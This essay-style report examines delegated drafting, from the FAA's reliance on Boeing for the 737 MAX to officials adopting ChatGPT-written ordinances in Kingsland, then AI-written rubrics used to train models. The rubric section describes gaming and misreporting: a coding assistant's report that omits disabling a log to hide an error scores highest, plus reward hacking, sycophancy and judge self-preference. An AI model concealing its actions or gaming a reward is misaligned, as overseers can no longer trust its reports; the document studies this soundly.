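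The Transportation Department's inspector general later found that the FAA had delegated more to Boeing as the project went on, from 28 of 87 certification plans early on to 79 of 91 by November 2016. The delegated work included the assessment of MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down by moving part of the tail. Boeing first designed it to make small movements in unusual high-speed manoeuvres. In 2016 the company extended it to low speeds and let it move the tail about four times as far. The software relied on a single sensor at a time. Faulty readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and the two crashes killed 346 people.

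In October 2019 the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from NASA and ten aviation authorities including the FAA, reported on the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX. It found that FAA staff had known too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing was testing it adequately. Boeing's documents did not present the system as a complete function, so readers had to piece it together. The panel believed that if the FAA's technical staff had known the details, they would probably have demanded a closer examination of how MCAS used the tail. It also urged the FAA to check whether the office overseeing Boeing had enough experienced specialists.

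The FAA also shared information poorly among its own staff. The inspector general reported in 2020 that some of the agency's flight-test staff knew about the more powerful version of MCAS, but key certification engineers and the people who decided how much training pilots needed did not.

The House of Representatives' transportation committee put more weight on concealment and pressure in its September 2020 report. Boeing had not told the FAA about a simulator test in which one of its pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, a delay the company rated as catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the FAA knew of the result and did not report it. In other disputes over Boeing aircraft, FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts after the company objected.

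These inquiries provide strong evidence that delegation can disable oversight, but weaker evidence that it does so by eroding skill. The panel believed that informed staff would have asked the right question, which implies that at least some of them still had the skill to ask it. They lacked the details, and experts who did object sometimes lost the argument. An AI-assisted office could fail in the same way even if its staff remained competent. Suppose it approves a definition of "deceptive techniques", and a later AI revision widens an exception three pages away. Staff might be able to recognise the problem but never learn that the exception had changed.

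It is also unclear how much delegation itself was to blame, because none of the inquiries could compare the 737 MAX with the same aircraft certified entirely by FAA staff. The FAA delegated partly because it had too few people to do all the work, so a shortage of expertise was a cause of delegation as well as a possible effect. In January 2020, an advisory committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary defended delegation as an effective part of the system, and flying had become far safer over the decades in which the FAA relied on delegation.

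Congress changed the arrangement in December 2020 without abolishing it. Under the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, the FAA must approve the individual engineers who act for it, and it may not delegate work on critical design features until it has reviewed the underlying assumptions about how people will respond. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information and face penalties for pressuring the engineers. The law also provided for more staff and training. The FAA had already taken back the final check on each new 737 MAX in 2019, and it returned some of this work to Boeing only in 2025.

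Despite the new rules, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in January 2024 because workers had not refitted the bolts that held it in place. This was a manufacturing failure rather than a design failure, but the lesson drawn by the FAA's head, Michael Whitaker, applies to both. He told senators that the agency had been too hands-off, focusing too much on auditing paperwork and too little on inspections. A regulator that read only AI-written drafts, and never examined the incidents behind them, could make the same mistake.

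### The chancellor trap

Niu (2026), in *The Chancellor Trap*, argues from the history of Imperial China that power gradually moves to whoever prepares a ruler's documents, a process Niu calls "chancellorization". The ruler keeps the formal right to decide, but the people who select the information and write the drafts gain the practical ability to govern.

The Ming dynasty is the closest parallel to AI drafting. In 1380 the Hongwu Emperor abolished the post of chief minister to take all executive power himself. There were too many reports for one person to handle, so a group of secretaries began reading them and attaching a proposed reply to each on a slip of paper. The emperor could approve a proposal with a stroke of red ink, but to reject it he had to think the matter through again and write a different reply. The dynasty's official history, as quoted by Niu, records that "whatever the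 Cabinet proposes, the Emperor approves".

Niu adds two older examples of how intermediaries gain power. Under the Tang dynasty, palace eunuchs who carried military documents began to decide which ones the emperor saw first. Niu compares them to AI systems that search for documents and show the user only the top few results. Under the Qin, a chancellor presented a deer at court, called it a horse and later punished the officials who had disagreed. Niu likens this to language models that learn to agree with their users because people rate agreement highly.

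The Ming case shows how an institution can come to rely on drafts without anyone losing skill. An emperor who could write excellent replies would still be tempted to approve the slips, because there were so many. This fits the experiment by Beck and colleagues, in which people accepted more wrong suggestions if rejecting one meant supplying the correct figure. But later Ming history also shows that control of the draft was only one source of power among several. The Wanli Emperor left many reports and appointments unanswered for years, and his secretaries could not put their drafts into effect. Eunuchs who wrote the red-ink approvals on behalf of other emperors sometimes had more influence than the secretaries.

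Niu also tested a related idea with data from ten rich democracies between 2016 and 2024. When a government put more of its services online, the AI Incident Database, which collects public reports of AI failures, was less likely to include any incident from that country the following year. A rise of 0.1 in the index of online services was associated with a fall of about ten percentage points in the chance of a recorded incident, assuming the index ran from 0 to 1, as it normally does. Niu suggests that highly digitised governments may absorb failures internally before the public hears of them.

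The evidence for this is thin. It consists of 80 observations, one per country per year, and the main result falls short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The result from a second method passes the threshold, but that method can use only six of the countries. Niu also reports that online services did not predict the number of incidents once at least one had occurred. However, that analysis uses the same 80 observations, which must include years with no incidents.

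The larger problem is that the index does not measure who drafts the rules. A government can put tax returns online while officials still write every rule themselves. Niu acknowledges that a country with few recorded incidents may really be safer, and that there is no way to tell this from concealment using public records. Niu points to Australia's "Robodebt" scheme and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which highly digitised governments wrongly pursued people for money for years before the scale of the harm became widely known. These cases prove that a record with few incidents can hide serious harm, but not that it usually does. They also concern automated enforcement against individuals rather than drafting. *The Chancellor Trap* is more useful as a description of how approval can become a habit than as evidence that AI has caused this.

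### Where AI differs from a contractor

The comparison with outsourcing holds best for learning by doing. Fiat's engineers struggled to specify and supervise parts they had never designed, and officials who have never defined an AI failure could similarly struggle to instruct a model or challenge its draft. Even more of the learning may be lost with AI, because when Fiat outsourced a dashboard, the supplier's engineers at least got the practice, whereas a language model does not normally learn from one office's awkward cases unless somebody records them and supplies them again.

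The comparison is weakest on motives. Consultants want to be hired again, ALEC's members want certain laws, and Boeing wanted its aircraft approved quickly and cheaply. Much of the harm in these cases came from the contractor's interests rather than the client's ignorance. An AI system earns no fee for extending a project, but its developer has commercial interests, and the state office might well be using a model from a company it regulates. The engineers who acted for the FAA also had legal duties, and investigators could question them about what they knew, whereas an office cannot hold a language model responsible in this way.

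Hiring a consultant takes a budget, a written specification and usually a competition between bidders. This is tedious, but it makes officials decide what they want before work starts. With AI, an official can get a definition in ten seconds without having thought about it. Offices will therefore probably delegate many small decisions about what terms mean that were never worth a consultant's contract. But AI is also cheap enough that staff could write their own version first and then compare it with several from AI, which few offices could afford to do with consultants.

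Staff can also question an AI about every clause at any hour, whereas contractors leave when the money runs out and take much of their reasoning with them. How much this helps depends on what staff know to ask. Fiat's engineers spoke to their suppliers every day, but that didn't give them control. A model's answers can also mislead. It may justify a clause with plausible reasons that had little to do with how it wrote the clause. If it tends to agree with its users, an official who hints that they like the draft may get only reasons to like it.

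Replacing an AI system is much easier than replacing a supplier that holds years of knowledge about a product. An office that distrusts one model can try another the same afternoon. That reduces its dependence on any single company, but it would not restore the staff's ability to draft. A new model may also produce a different interpretation of "deceptive techniques", and staff who did not know why they had adopted the first interpretation would have trouble choosing between the two.

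Work outsourced to contractors is still done by people, so an organisation that regrets outsourcing can hire people with the same skills. Fiat was able to rebuild part of its expertise by recruiting specialists because suppliers and engineering firms had kept training them. If one regulator stops drafting, it can likewise recruit from law firms, universities and other agencies. But if those employers also leave their drafting to AI, there may be far fewer experienced drafters to hire.

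## What have the first cases of AI-assisted policymaking shown?

Many public employees now use AI at work, but it is much less clear how many use it to write rules. More than 40 per cent of US public-sector employees used tools such as ChatGPT or Claude for their jobs in 2025, up from 28 per cent in the second quarter of 2024, according to Gallup figures cited in Transformer's *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (2026). That figure does not distinguish between employees who used AI to format a spreadsheet and those who used it to write a by-law.

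A few governments have made AI an official part of lawmaking. In April 2025 the United Arab Emirates approved a new office that will use AI to help write and amend laws, and officials expect it to make lawmaking up to 70 per cent faster. Britain's more modest Humphrey tools, announced in January 2025, help civil servants with tasks such as sorting responses to public consultations and searching old parliamentary debates. In July 2025 Virginia's governor ordered an AI review of the state's regulations to find rules that contradict statutes or repeat one another.

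Elsewhere, individual politicians and officials have started using chatbots. Monique Priestley, a state legislator in Vermont, uses them to summarise bills, do research and help with early drafts, according to Transformer's *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?*. In 2023 a councillor in Porto Alegre, Brazil, asked ChatGPT for an ordinance on stolen water meters and submitted it unchanged. His colleagues passed it before he told them ChatGPT had written it, as Jeantet and Savarese reported in *Brazilian city enacts an ordinance secretly written by a surprising new staffer* (2023). DiRienzo (2026), in *Should officials use AI to write laws?*, reported that a commissioner in Fulton County, Georgia, had accused colleagues of relying on AI to draft major county policy.

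### Kingsland's data-centre ordinance

The best-documented case is Kingsland, Georgia, a city of about 20,000 people. In autumn 2026 Steven Hsieh, a reporter writing for Transformer, asked more than 120 local governments for the chatbot sessions behind their laws. Lee Spell, Kingsland's city manager since 2014, sent him the entire history of a free ChatGPT account, which contained 1,974 sessions between November 2023 and September 2026.

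In December 2025, Spell heard talk of a data centre coming to Kingsland, which had no building standards for one. He gave ChatGPT regulations that DeKalb County, which includes part of Atlanta, was considering, and told it to "rewrite this as a new ordinance" for Kingsland. It produced a draft in under a minute. ChatGPT wrote and edited most of the document, including its standards for water and noise and its rules for testing generators. The city council passed it 3–0 on March 9, 2026, with one member absent. Before the vote, a council member praised the work and admitted not knowing who had done it.

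The ordinance sorted data centres by size, required large ones to get a special permit and kept them 500 feet from residential areas in most cases, according to News4JAX's *Kingsland to reconsider data center rules* (2026). It also limited large data centres to light and heavy industrial zones, but Kingsland's code has no heavy industrial zone, according to Raw Story's *'Reword this without sound like we broke the law'* (2026). The reference to one may have been left over from the DeKalb text. During the eleven weeks the city had the draft, anyone could have found the mistake in a few minutes by comparing it with Kingsland's own zoning code.

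Another clause let the city manager waive the requirement for closed-loop cooling, which reuses water. This is a policy choice rather than a mistake. A council might want that flexibility, or it might prefer to make the decision itself, since a large data centre can draw heavily on the local water supply. But council members who didn't know who had written the ordinance could not easily ask why it gave the manager this power.

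The most serious problem was that Kingsland had not held the public hearing that Georgia law requires before a city makes a zoning decision. Eleven days after the vote, a businessman named Kirk Tovey asked the city to rezone nearly 700 acres for an industrial park that could include data centres. Spell learned about the missing hearing in April, at a meeting with Emily Floore of the environmental group St. Marys Riverkeeper. Later that day, while writing a follow-up email to her, he asked ChatGPT to "reword this without sound like we broke the law". Spell maintains that a hearing may not have been necessary.

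The city soon said in a public notice that it needed to re-examine how the rules fitted its zoning regulations, and Spell apologised for an "unintentional procedural oversight". The city proposed suspending the ordinance for 90 days. Tovey withdrew his application on May 4, days after the commander of a nearby naval submarine base had asked the mayor to delay it because of concerns about water and electricity (The Current, *Florida businessman suspends data center plans in Camden County*, 2026). Spell recommended a moratorium on data centres (The Current, *Camden set to vote on data center moratorium amid Kingsland rezone vote*, 2026), and the council later rescinded the ordinance (Downing, *Georgia city manager used ChatGPT to draft a data center ordinance*, 2026).

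It would be unfair to blame ChatGPT for the missing hearing, since Spell asked it for an ordinance and people also forgot hearings before chatbots existed. But Kingsland has a small staff, and Spell often does work that would otherwise go to an in-house lawyer. A lawyer who had drafted the ordinance would probably also have told him how to adopt it. ChatGPT took over the drafting, but nobody took over advising him on procedure.

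DeKalb County took much longer over its own rules. Its commissioners began discussing them in July 2025 and unanimously rejected them in June 2026, according to WABE's *DeKalb Commission denies data center regulations*. If this was the proposal that Spell had found, Kingsland adopted a version of rules that DeKalb itself eventually rejected. DeKalb still had no finished ordinance, but it had some protection because it had stopped accepting applications for data centres during the debate.

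### A fee that the water superintendent didn't recognise

A second Kingsland ordinance shows more clearly how a chatbot can expand a job. It dealt with backflow, which happens when dirty water runs backwards from a building into the public supply. ChatGPT offered to turn a draft into a full ordinance, then to add a resolution setting fees, then to write a guide for staff. According to Raw Story, Spell answered "yes" each time, and within two weeks the city had adopted the result with hardly any changes. But the package required a $25 registration fee every year, and the city's water superintendent told Hsieh that it should have been charged only once. The package also included a fee that the superintendent didn't recognise, Downing reported.

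Kingsland therefore still employed someone who understood water charges and could see what was wrong with the fees, but that expertise didn't reach the draft in time. Fiat was in a similar position when its component experts worked in research centres while its project engineers dealt with the suppliers.

Other documents took even less time. ChatGPT wrote a policy on racial and other discrimination from a single prompt, and the city passed it four days later with only the contact details changed, according to AI Governance Institute's *ChatGPT Wrote Kingsland's Laws. No One Was Told* (2026), a summary of Hsieh's investigation. A policy on pregnant workers took about 15 seconds to generate. Some sessions lasted only three minutes before the text went on the council's agenda.

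Spell says that a person reviews every ordinance and that the city uses ChatGPT's text as written if it needs no editing. An unedited draft doesn't prove that nobody read it carefully, and many cities adopt standard anti-discrimination policies from templates, with or without AI. The chat logs also don't record what Spell did outside the chats. But he reviewed the backflow package too, and its fees were wrong. The council was not an independent check either, because nobody had told its members that they were voting on AI-written text.

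### South Africa's draft AI policy

South Africa's Department of Communications and Digital Technologies drafted the government's policy on AI, and the Cabinet approved it for public comment. The government published the draft on April 10, 2026, and gave the public two months to respond. Journalists then found that some of the works in its reference list did not exist. According to SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026), an internal inquiry confirmed this, and the minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the whole policy on April 26.

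The policy contained fictitious references, but the use of AI is an inference. Malatsi said the "most plausible explanation" was that someone had included AI-generated citations without checking them. This is very likely right, since language models often invent convincing references and officials rarely do. But the reference list doesn't show how much of the policy AI wrote. Staff could have argued over every principle for months and used a chatbot only to fill in the references, or they could have asked it for the whole document. These two possibilities have very different implications for the department's competence.

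At least three groups could have caught the problem before publication: the policy's drafters, those responsible for quality assurance, and the Cabinet. Ministers can't be expected to look up footnotes, and probably assumed that someone else had. Malatsi promised consequences for those responsible for drafting and quality assurance. Those consequences may be deserved, but they also fit Green's warning that requiring review tends to shift blame towards the employee who was supposed to catch the error.

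A false reference is about the easiest kind of error to find, much like the wrong reporting deadline in the imagined New York guidance. Finding one takes no expertise, so the South African case clearly shows that checking failed but is weak evidence of lost skill. It also raises doubts about how carefully anyone checked the parts that are harder to judge, such as what the policy left out.

Malatsi said the failure was more than a technical issue. There is a good argument for that view, because references in a policy are supposed to show why the government chose one option over another. If a policy recommends a new regulator based on a study that doesn't exist, the recommendation loses its support even if it is sensible, and officials have to work out whether they had any other reason for it. The new draft is due no earlier than March 2027, so the country will have waited more than ten months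 to have a draft policy again.

### The lawyers who repair Congress's bills

Congressional staff and outside groups now use Claude and ChatGPT to draft legislation for the US House of Representatives. The drafts then go to the Office of the Legislative Counsel, where nonpartisan lawyers who turn members' ideas into bills have to check them. These lawyers are very good at finding errors. The AI-written drafts contain wrong terms and incorrect citations, and they miss small details that matter in a statute, according to Engadget's *AI-generated bills are reportedly causing problems in the Capitol*.

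All these accounts go back to an investigation by Politico, which interviewed eight current and former officials who have worked with the office. Its most widely repeated finding is that the lawyers spend longer fixing AI-drafted bills than they would spend writing them from scratch. *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write* (Stan, 2026) traces this to one anonymous person who had advised the office on the technology. The claim is that person's impression, and nobody seems to have timed the work. It is plausible, though, and resembles what Dartmouth's researchers found about doctors editing AI-written replies to patients.

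Repair might take longer because a lawyer who starts from a finished text has to work out what the member wants, which a conversation with the member's staff would have made clear. If the text punishes only companies that "knowingly" break a rule, the member may have insisted on that word, or Claude may have added it because similar laws contain it. The lawyer has to ask, and the staff member who sent the bill may not know.

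The office was already busy in the Congress of 2023 and 2024, when it prepared 30,494 bills, nearly three times as many as members introduced. Requests for legislation were 72 per cent higher in 2025 than two years earlier, according to Gizmodo's *It's absolutely terrifying AI is reportedly slopping up the bills in Congress*. AI may have contributed to the increase, since it makes a bill much easier to start, but the figure doesn't separate AI-written requests from others.

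The office has also hired many new lawyers. It had 78 in 2025, which Stan reports is 59 per cent more than in the Congress of 2019 and 2020. Over the same period their average experience fell by 22 per cent, and 58 per cent of them now have less than ten years' service. Because there are more lawyers, their combined years of service still rose by about 24 per cent (1.59 × 0.78 = 1.24). But demand has grown much faster, and senior lawyers have more juniors to train while they deal with it.

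Of these cases, the office best supports the view that people who draft regularly are good at judging drafts. Its lawyers write legislation every day, and they find faults that congressional staff missed. But they are specialists the office selected and trained for this work, so we can't credit their skill to practice alone. Their oversight could weaken without any loss of skill if many more AI-written bills arrive and leave them less time for each one.

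If AI drafting weakens judgement, it will probably do so first among congressional staff. Staff who once had to explain a policy to a lawyer and answer awkward questions about it can now send eight pages of statutory language instead. Some evidently do not read what they send. *City Manager Prompts ChatGPT* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Representative Anna Paulina Luna was caught using Claude to write language for the annual defence bill after the chatbot's advice ended up in the public record along with the text. Such carelessness with borrowed text is not new, as a Florida resolution in 2011 still contained ALEC's mission statement.

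### Transportation rules in 20 minutes

Kingsland's use of ChatGPT grew out of one busy official's habits, but the US Department of Transportation planned to make AI drafting routine. In December 2025 it demonstrated a version of Google's Gemini to more than 100 employees, including senior lawyers and staff who write rules. ProPublica revealed the plan in January 2026. An attendee told ProPublica that the presenter had said Gemini could do 80 to 90 per cent of the work of writing regulations.

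The department's main reason was speed. Federal rules can take months or years to write. Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, wanted to go from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days, and told colleagues it should take no more than 20 minutes to get a draft from Gemini. According to meeting notes, he said the department did not need a perfect rule or even a very good one. "We want good enough," he said, adding that the department was "flooding the zone".

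Staff, some of whom had been writing rules for decades, would mostly check what Gemini wrote. The presenter was not very worried that Gemini might make things up, because employees would be there to catch it. One employee understood this to mean that their job would be to proofread its output.

The demonstration suggested a problem with this division of labour. The presenter asked the audience for a topic and typed some keywords into Gemini, which produced something that looked like a notice of a proposed rule. But one employee recalled that it lacked the text of the regulation, so Gemini had apparently written only the explanation for the rule.

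In that explanation, called the preamble, an American agency gives its reasons and responds to objections. A staff member remembered the presenter saying that most of what goes into preambles is "word salad". Many preambles are long and repetitive, but writing one is also how officials find out whether they have a reason for each choice. Someone who has to explain why a rule requires inspections every 12 months may discover that nobody remembers, or that the interval was set for older equipment. If Gemini writes the paragraph, it will supply a plausible reason, and a proofreader has little cause to ask whether it was the department's reason.

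The figure of 80 to 90 per cent is also hard to interpret. Gemini might well write nine-tenths of the words in a rule, but a single line, such as the inspection interval, may take an engineer several weeks to decide. The department could delegate most of the writing and lose very little if staff still have those weeks, but if the 30-day target removes them, it will have delegated the decision as well.

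Thirty days is a fair amount of time to check one draft that took 20 minutes to produce. The bigger risk is having too many drafts to check, because the department has fewer people to review them than it used to. It had lost almost 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 lawyers, since President Trump returned to office. The department had therefore lost some of the expertise needed to check Gemini's work before it started relying on Gemini.

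Opinions inside the government differed. Mike Horton, the department's acting chief AI officer until August 2025, compared the plan to letting a high-school intern write the rules and warned that people would get hurt. A cybersecurity official at one of the department's agencies expected that people would eventually do little more than monitor AI systems working with each other. Two senior technology officials suspected that the department's claim to lead the whole government was exaggerated, and one called it marketing.

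By the time ProPublica reported the plan, the department had already used AI to draft a still-unpublished rule for the Federal Aviation Administration, according to a staff member who had been briefed. The same agency had relied on Boeing to check much of the 737 MAX.

Courts may be the toughest reviewers. American judges can strike down a rule if the agency did not rationally connect its evidence to its decision. At a panel in July 2026, Lauren McFerran of the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, a labour group, warned that an agency might struggle to show this connection if it could not explain how an AI system had reached its conclusions, according to Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*. A left-leaning coalition that opposes the administration's deregulation sponsored the panel, so its members had reasons to stress the legal risk. Still, a court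 that asks an agency to justify its choices is testing something close to deliberative competence, though only after the rule is finished and only if somebody sues.

### Errors that staff caught in Bellingham and Everett

Two cities in Washington State provide some more encouraging evidence. Sanford (2025) obtained thousands of pages of chat logs, mainly from Bellingham and Everett, for *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work*. City staff had used ChatGPT for policy documents, summaries of legislation, grids for scoring contract bids, and a great many emails. Both cities were adopting formal policies on staff use of AI.

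The logs show staff catching mistakes as they worked. ChatGPT invented passenger figures for Bellingham's airport, and cited a state law that doesn't exist when an Everett police officer asked it for a social media policy. When ChatGPT reported that 29 public comments expressed concern about rapid development, an Everett employee replied that the comments seemed to support more housing. Everett's city council later approved updates to the city's long-term plan that included long passages written by ChatGPT, and the published documents do not appear to contain factual errors.

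In these cases, the person who caught the error knew something that had not come from the draft. The employee who questioned the summary had read the comments, the water superintendent knew how the city charged for registration, and the congressional lawyers knew the statutes. In the Washington logs, ChatGPT also praised city policies as "well-crafted" and "impressively broad and forward-looking", which does not help anyone looking for weaknesses. Staff who caught an invented airport figure might still not notice a missing policy option.

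Disclosure worked less well than checking. In July 2024, Everett told its staff to label AI-generated material that it released for public policy decisions, but it later released some without a label. None of the records Sanford reviewed had a label.

### What can these cases prove?

The cases support the second link in the erosion claim well, that reviewing a draft does not replace writing one. In Kingsland, and almost certainly in South Africa, officials approved AI-written material with errors they probably would not have made themselves, such as inventing an academic article or assigning data centres to a zone their city doesn't have.

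The first cases provide almost no evidence on whether judgement fades, because nobody measured it. Spell may have been as good at spotting a bad ordinance in 2026 as he was in 2023 but checked less often, or he may never have been good at it. A city manager is not usually a legal drafter, and Kingsland's ordinances may have been worse before ChatGPT. Hsieh presents the logs as a real-world example of how AI can gradually erode human judgement. The logs do show Spell handing over more and more decisions about wording, but they would look much the same whether or not his own ability had changed.

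Several of these institutions were already weakened before they delegated drafting to AI. Kingsland had too few staff, the Transportation Department had lost lawyers, and Everett's communications team took up AI after staffing cuts. Congress had been losing drafting capacity for decades, according to TaxProf Blog. If these institutions now oversee their drafts poorly, AI may have worsened an existing problem or only exposed it.

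Readers also can't work out from news reports how often AI drafting goes wrong, because journalists are much more likely to cover a failure than a routine success. Suppose governments adopt 1,000 AI-drafted rules, and 20 of them contain an embarrassing error. If journalists write about half of those 20 and one in a hundred of the rest, readers will hear about ten failures and about ten successes. They might conclude that AI drafting fails half the time, when the true rate is 2 per cent.

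The reported cases are also biased toward errors that anyone can verify, such as a fictitious reference or a zone that isn't on the map. A definition that is slightly too narrow is much harder to write a news story about, and the people it wrongly excludes may never find out. So the reported cases probably miss most of the subtle errors, which matter more for oversight, and exaggerate how often AI drafts contain obvious ones.

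Secrecy makes both problems worse. Hsieh filed more than 150 records requests. Some governments refused, many were still searching when he published, and a handful sent screenshots of a few sessions. Only Spell handed over everything, and a city manager who does that may be unusually honest or relaxed about AI. Governments with something to hide had reason to refuse, but so did careful ones whose lawyers advised them to.

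Researchers could still use the Kingsland archive for a better study than any done so far. It covers nearly three years of one official's drafting, including documents that caused no trouble. Experienced municipal lawyers could check every ordinance Kingsland adopted in that period and the three years before it for errors, without knowing which ones ChatGPT had written. This would give an error rate and a proper baseline to compare it with, although only for one small city. To find out whether officials' judgement had changed, researchers would have to test the officials themselves, and in Kingsland the first test would have had to take place in November 2023.

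## What changes when AI writes the standards by which AI is judged?

A model that writes a rubric for judging language models may share the weaknesses of the models that people will judge by it. For example, a model that tends to leave awkward facts out of its reports may also leave "mentions awkward facts" out of a list of what makes a good report. The Kingsland case was different, because ChatGPT's mistake of assigning data centres to a zone that didn't exist had nothing to do with how ChatGPT behaves.

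AI companies face this problem more directly than regulators do. They use rubrics to train models as well as test them, and researchers increasingly have models write the rubrics.

### From a rubric to a training signal

Suppose an AI company wants its coding assistant to report honestly on each job it finishes. Staff ask a language model for a rubric and get this one:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
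| States whether the job is finished | 4 |
| Gives the results of the tests | 3 |
| Lists the files that changed | 2 |
| Is clearly organised | 1 |

Another language model, the judge, reads each report and decides whether it meets each criterion. The score is the points earned divided by the points available. One report covers everything on the list and admits that the assistant switched off a log to get rid of an error message, but it scores 0.9 because it rambles. A second report covers the same list neatly, doesn't mention the log, and scores 1.0.

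If the company only wants to test the assistant, it can average the scores. To train it, the company has the assistant write several reports on the same job and compares each score with the group's average. If four reports score 1.0, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6, the average is 0.8. The training software then adjusts the assistant's weights to make reports like the first two more likely and reports like the last two less likely. It most strongly favors the neat report that didn't mention the log, because that report scored highest.

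In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used this method to train a small model on medical and science questions, with 16 answers per question and 7 to 20 criteria per rubric. In a small demonstration in *Autorubric* (2026), the judge cost only about $12 for 50 rounds of training.

The judge may not make up for a gap in the list. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) reproduces instructions for the judge to consider only the listed criteria and ignore its own opinions and outside knowledge. These instructions probably make scores more consistent, but a judge that could have spotted the missing log has to disregard it.

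Adding the missing criterion may not be enough either. If the company gives one point for disclosing disabled logs, both reports score 10 out of 11, because one report's neatness makes up for its concealment. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes this weakness of summed points, where an answer that fails a critical criterion can recover the loss by meeting easier ones. If disclosure earned five points, the honest report would win 14 to 10, but somebody has to decide that honesty about logs matters five times as much as neatness.

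### Who writes the criteria?

In 2022, Anthropic's researchers introduced Constitutional AI, in which a model used a short list of written principles to criticise and revise its own answers, and then to pick the better of two answers. People still chose the principles, and the same list applied to every question. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) traces today's rubric-based training back to this method.

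For HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 test of medical chatbots, doctors wrote separate criteria for each of 5,000 conversations. They wrote 48,562 yes-or-no criteria in total, according to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of research on rubrics. Few organisations can afford to hire hundreds of doctors every time they need a test.

Gunjal and colleagues had models write most of their rubrics, usually working from a reference answer to each question. Some of the 2026 systems in the survey use a single model to write the rubric, score the answers and learn from the scores. People still design these systems but may never read the criteria. The survey calls human expertise the gold standard for rubrics and warns that a bad rubric can make a judge's decisions worse.

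### How do AI-written rubrics compare with experts'?

Gunjal and colleagues trained the same small model with different rubrics and tested it on 1,000 held-back HealthBench conversations. The model scored 34.8 per cent after training with doctors' rubrics and 35.9 per cent with rubrics that an AI wrote using reference answers. When the AI wrote rubrics without reference answers, the score fell to 32.0 per cent, which was still higher than the 23.9 per cent the model scored when it was trained with a judge that simply rated each answer from 1 to 10.

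These results suggest that AI can write rubrics about as useful for training as doctors' rubrics if it has a good answer to work from. Somebody still has to supply that answer, and there may not be one in a new area of AI oversight, where people haven't yet agreed what a good incident report looks like.

AI-written rubrics did much worse in Zhang, Zhou and colleagues' *RubricBench* (2026), in which AI judges have to pick the answer people preferred from each of 1,147 pairs. Gemini 3 Flash was right 58 per cent of the time with rubrics it wrote and 85 per cent with rubrics written by people. Random guessing would get 50 per cent. Generating more rubrics or revising them repeatedly didn't close the gap, and the best of five methods reproduced only 54 per cent of the human criteria.

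One task was to write a program that translates every possible SQL query into another database's query language. This isn't realistic, and the human-written rubric required answers to acknowledge that. The AI-written rubric treated the task as feasible and required particular software tools. As a result, the judge rejected an answer that acknowledged the problem and accepted one that falsely claimed to handle every case.

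Zhang and colleagues chose hard pairs, including many in which the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary questions. Better models are also now available, but the gap was still 22 percentage points for Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 27 for the much less capable GPT-4o mini.

More elaborate methods have helped a little. Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, had a model draft several rubrics, add missing criteria and remove misleading ones. They then ranked answers from eight models twice, once with these rubrics and once with experts' rubrics. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.43, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. That was higher than for any other automated method they tried. They still recommend that experts always review the results, which they say takes far less time than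 writing rubrics from scratch.

Experts' rubrics are imperfect, though. Tkachenko and colleagues excluded one set of chemistry tasks because its expert-written criteria were vague or inconsistent. They also found that the human-written answers in HealthBench did not score highly on HealthBench's own rubrics. So when an AI's rubric differs from an expert's, the AI is not always wrong.

Newer models seem to generate most of the right criteria but select poorly among them. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *The Coverage Selection Gap*, studied the checks that lawyers make before a merger or a large contract. GPT-5.6 Sol produced 336 to 478 possible criteria for each of four tasks, covering an average of 87.6 per cent of the criteria in the experts' rubrics. When an automatic method cut each list to 60, coverage fell to 34.9 per cent. Sixty well-chosen criteria would have kept all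 of the original coverage.

The selection method was crude because it favoured criteria that resembled many others on the list, so it tended to drop unusual ones. A single request to GPT-5.6 Sol did much better, covering about 78 per cent of the experts' criteria. The same model also decided which criteria matched, and no human checked its decisions, so all these figures are uncertain. But a company that gave its staff the long list would rely on them to know which 60 of 400 criteria mattered, which might be hard for staff who had never written a rubric.

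### Good scores, worse answers

A gap in a rubric does more damage in training than in testing, because training can teach a model to exploit it. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a small model on medical questions using automatically generated rubrics. Three leading AI models then compared its answers with those it gave before training. They chose the trained model's answers on 85.8 per cent of questions when judging with the rubrics, but chose the original model's answers on 78.4 per cent when judging without them. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much wordier.

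About 90 per cent of the points in these rubrics rewarded an answer for including something, and less than 9 per cent depended on avoiding errors or other faults. It is much easier to list what an answer should contain than all the ways it might mislead. Doctors have the same difficulty. In HealthBench, whose rubrics doctors wrote, 76 per cent of the points rewarded including something. Mahmoud and colleagues did not establish that this imbalance caused the decline in quality, and the judges that detected the decline were AI models.

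Researchers can look for such gaps before training starts. *RubricArmor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rubric that checks only whether an answer names Paris as the capital of France, so an answer that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks. In the paper's system, one AI agent writes bad answers that satisfy the rubric, and another revises the rubric to catch them. The revised rubrics picked the better of two answers 77 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent for rubrics written in one go.

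But the same model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, wrote the bad answers, confirmed that they were bad and repaired the rubric. This process can uncover faults that the model can detect when it checks for them. It will not report an undisclosed change to a log if it doesn't classify that change as a fault.

### Self-preference

Self-preference is the tendency of an AI evaluator to score its own outputs, or similar ones, too highly. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) measured it in eight recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen. Each model answered 620 questions from practising doctors, then ranked all eight answers to each question without knowing which model had written them. To account for differences in quality between answers, the researchers compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the ranks the other seven gave it.

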